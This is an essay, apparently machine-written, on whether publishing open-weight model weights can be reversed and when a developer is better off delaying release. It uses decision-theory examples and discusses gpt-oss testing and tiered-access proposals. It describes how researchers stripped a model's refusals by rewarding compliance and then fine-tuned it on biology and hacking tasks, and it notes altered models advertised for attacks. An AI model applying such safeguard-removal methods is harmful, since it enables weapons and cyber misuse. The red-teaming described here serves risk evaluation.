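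The experiment is good evidence that leaving material out of the training data can affect how a model behaves after release. It is weaker evidence that filtering would stop a well-funded group, because the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The models were also small, and the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Casper and colleagues describe the wider results as mixed. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and less well against toxic language or on narrow scientific topics. One team that tried it on gpt-oss found it ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, as they do in computer security. Filtering cannot fix models that are already public.

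### Reversing the effects

Nobody can reverse everything that people have done with a model, whether it is open or closed. When OpenAI withdrew its update to GPT-4o, it stopped the flattery but did not change what users had already done on the model's advice. Images that people have made with an open-weight generator also remain after a host removes the generator. The IEEE Spectrum article describes a study in which the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one forum in a single month and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal.

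Closing a service stops it from causing new harm, but someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using them to cause harm. People can sometimes repair the damage without doing anything to the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues list restoring a hacked computer system from offline backups among the ways to recover from AI-assisted attacks. The benefits of a release last too. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best available, and withdrawing it now would not erase their findings.

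Little is yet known about how much harm altered models have caused. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended them and classified a quarter of these as explicitly malicious. That is evidence of intent, but a malicious program may never hurt anyone. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet occurred, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

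### How a release loses importance

Even if copies last indefinitely, a release may matter less as time passes, partly because the largest models need expensive computers and most people can do little with the weights alone. This cost limits small groups more than large ones and does little to limit the use of small models. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries were models small enough to run easily on consumer graphics cards and laptops. Compression also lowers the hardware requirements, and computers keep getting better.

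Removing a model from the main hosts may reduce its use by more than the number of surviving copies would suggest. 10a Labs found that growth in programs using altered models tracked ease of installation more closely than the number of people uploading them. About 43% of the programs referred to Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, while 14% referred to direct downloads from Hugging Face. If the people who write such programs mostly choose what is convenient, making a model less convenient will deter many of them.

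Newer models also replace older ones. Casper said in late 2025 that a powerful new open-weight model was appearing every few weeks and leading the rankings until the next one arrived. Few people who want a capable model today would choose the LLaMA of 2023, so its leak matters much less than it did. But its replacements are stronger and often have open weights too, so this should not reassure anyone worried about what such models can do. Users also don't always switch to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already old when Runway removed it, but it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face.

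## What irreversibility implies for the decision to release

Since nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a reason to delay release. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer can learn by waiting. If it would learn nothing in six months, it would face the same choice then and would have lost six months of the model's benefits.

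### The value of waiting

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth to keep. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land for now has an extra value, the chance to learn more before deciding whether to develop it. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves this value out.

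In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

The usual name for this extra value is quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The case for delay is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, and it holds less generally when people can commit by degrees. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, because anyone with one complete copy can make more.

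### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% probability that its new model is dangerous. Publishing the weights brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. (These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.) Releasing now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is more than zero, so a developer that had to decide today, once and for all, should release. But suppose it can first run a test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. The test takes time, and the delay cuts the benefit of a harmless model from 10 to 8. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer keeps it and loses nothing. Waiting is worth

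0.95 × 8 = 7.6

Waiting is better by 3.1 on average, because the test prevents an expected loss of 5 while the delay gives up an expected 1.9. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%.

Suppose the developer could recall a dangerous model fast enough to limit the harm to 10. The developer could then release the model and see what happened. Releasing now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0, which is better than waiting. It is still better as long as the harm stays below 38, so it might be enough for hosts to remove most copies or for victims to repair the damage quickly.

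The same calculation shows how a company and the public can disagree. If the company gets all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, releasing now is worth 9.0 to the company and waiting is worth 7.6, even though waiting is still better for everyone together.

A rival changes the calculation again. Suppose another company will publish an equivalent model just as the test finishes, so that only 20% of the effects, good or bad, fall before then. The other 80% will happen whatever the developer does, unless someone stops the rival. Measured against that baseline, releasing now adds 20% of 4.5, or 0.9. Waiting adds nothing if the model is harmless, because the rival's model supplies the same benefits from then on. It adds something only if the test finds a danger and the bad result stops the rival too. If the probability of stopping the rival is q, waiting is worth

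0.05 × 80 × q = 4q

This is more than 0.9 when q is above 22.5%. So restraint can still be worthwhile when there is a rival, but only if it influences the rival. If a developer keeps a bad test result to itself, q is close to zero.

The example assumes that the developer knows the probability is 5%, although in practice people's estimates differ by large factors. It also assumes that the test is perfect, that harms and benefits are measured on one scale, and that the developer's choice doesn't make the rival hurry.

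The example also assumes that the developer can learn about the danger without releasing the model. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher made the same kind of assumption, since in their model information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If some dangers appear only when many people use a model, the developer learns less by waiting than the example suggests. This is a good argument for giving people some access early, but a weaker one for publishing weights early, because a developer that discovers the danger afterwards can apply the lesson only to its next model.

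Economists who model business decisions about AI usually study a different kind of irreversibility. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm deciding whether to adopt AI can't recover the money it spends on deployment. Besides deploying or waiting, it can run a small pilot and learn from it. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models the timing of AI product releases and distinguishes cheap patches, which a company can easily reverse, from costly overhauls, which it can't. In both models the company bears the loss from its own mistake, but when a developer publishes dangerous weights, much of the harm falls on other people. The developer can't run a pilot by giving the weights to a few outsiders, because it couldn't take them back, though it can offer the model as a closed service first.

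### What tests can find

Tests of AI models are imperfect, but they can still be worth waiting for. Suppose a test never rejects a harmless model, and a dangerous model that passes does the full 100 units of harm. Waiting is then better than releasing now if the test catches more than 38% of dangerous models.

In 2025, OpenAI ran one of the most thorough pre-release tests of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Developers had often reported how frequently a model refused harmful requests, but that is a poor guide to the risks of a model that others can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like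 it from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from security competitions.

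The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In hacking it scored below o3, and neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

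This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it estimates what someone else could turn the model into. The estimate may still be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have unlimited time. A method invented in 2027 will work on weights that OpenAI published in 2025, and no test in 2025 could have included it. The comparison with other open-weight models, by contrast, probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training.

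A good test result is also harder to interpret than a bad one. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction.

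Real tests therefore tend to show that a model is dangerous or give an inconclusive result, whereas the test in the example shows whether a model is dangerous or harmless. An inconclusive result is still useful. If a test catches half of all dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2.6% chance of being dangerous instead of 5%. But this is still above 2%, the risk at which a better test would be worth another delay of the same length and with the same downsides.

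### How soon someone else will publish

The value of waiting also depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, and estimates of this gap have shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In June 2026, Zhang cited a later Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. Perrigo's figure of three to six months is lower still, but it is only for the gap between open models and the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face hack.

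These figures measure different things, so they don't show exactly how fast the gap is closing. On some tests there has been no gap. Zhang notes that on many well-known reasoning tests, an open-weight DeepSeek model from December 2025 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 and about as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. A developer would most like to know the gap in dangerous abilities, which may differ from the gap in general abilities.

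The 20% in the example is realistic for a company with a leading closed model. If people use a model for about two years, a gap of three to six months is an eighth to a quarter of that time. But a company whose model only matches what others have already published gains very little time by waiting. OpenAI was roughly in this position in 2025, since on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

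The chance that a bad result stops the rival, q, is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues give a discouraging example from 2025. Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure that risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, no common standard required DeepSeek to consider Anthropic's finding.

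### When to release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that publishing weights is irreversible, but ask how much risk it adds. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. Models were much weaker in February 2024, when the paper appeared, so this finding is little comfort about current ones. Marginal risk is still the right thing to ask about, and the example uses the same comparison when it measures a release against what the rival will do anyway.

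The approach has a weakness when many developers use it, because if each compares its model with the best one already public, a series of small increases in risk can add up to one that nobody would have accepted in a single step. Wallace and colleagues give this warning about their own results and recommend looking at the total risk as well. Rivalry creates a similar problem, since two companies can each justify publishing on the grounds that the other is about to.

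In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the idea that model weights should always be public. Because publication is permanent, they want a careful analysis of costs and benefits before each release. They argue that publishing a model that can create weapons of mass destruction would clearly be irresponsible, and they propose an international agreement not to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist.

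They also give a reason to wait that the example leaves out. Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation gives governments time to strengthen society's defences, even if nobody learns anything new about the model. In the example, better defences would reduce the loss of 100. A temporary delay is therefore more useful than people assume when they object that others will publish eventually.

Supporters of openness reply that withholding a model also does harm. Keeping a jar of evils shut would have harmed no one, but a model may be more like Babrius's jar of good things. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can study how the model works inside. Users can also decide what the model should and should not say, whereas one company decides this for everyone who uses a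 closed model. Even the permanence of a release is useful, because companies regularly retire closed models, and other scientists then can't repeat experiments that relied on them.

Models less capable than the newest ones also provide most of these benefits, so the benefits support openness in general better than they support publishing any particular model. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes the bolder argument that publishing even models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm. Its author expects that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. But outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep AI under human control, and the author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly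 30%.

If this is right, waiting can also be irreversible, because safety research is no use if it comes too late. But the numbers are guesses, and they aren't entirely consistent. The post mentions an added risk of somewhat more than 0.1% a year and puts the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate of 100,000 requires either a chance closer to 0.3% or a deadlier pandemic.

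The benefit is even less certain. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. The author calls the reduction in risk "pretty uncertain" and would not campaign for such releases. The benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Even the author thinks publishing probably becomes harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

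Several proposals fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. Özcan and colleagues want openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. For the riskiest models that still have clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access, which regulators would assign. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The public could not download the most capable models.

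Toh and Jain describe this top tier as "at or near the frontier", which is awkward because the frontier moves. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. They partly solve this by giving the most weight to tests for dangerous abilities in borderline cases. A fixed standard of that kind makes more sense than one that shifts automatically as newer models appear, although a model could reasonably move to a lower tier once defences against it had improved.

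*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models. It recommends that developers publish a model in full only if the risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed. They would release riskier models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of any that crossed a red line. These are recommendations, so they don't show that Z.AI's competitors would stop after a bad test result, but shared red lines are one of the few ways to raise q.

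Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners examined the model first, then more people could use it as a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model, which answers much of the objection that people can't learn about a model without releasing it. A staged release can't reveal everything that people will do with the published weights, and someone did advertise an altered GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks. That alone doesn't make the release a mistake, because the advertisement isn't evidence that the altered model could do more than models already available.
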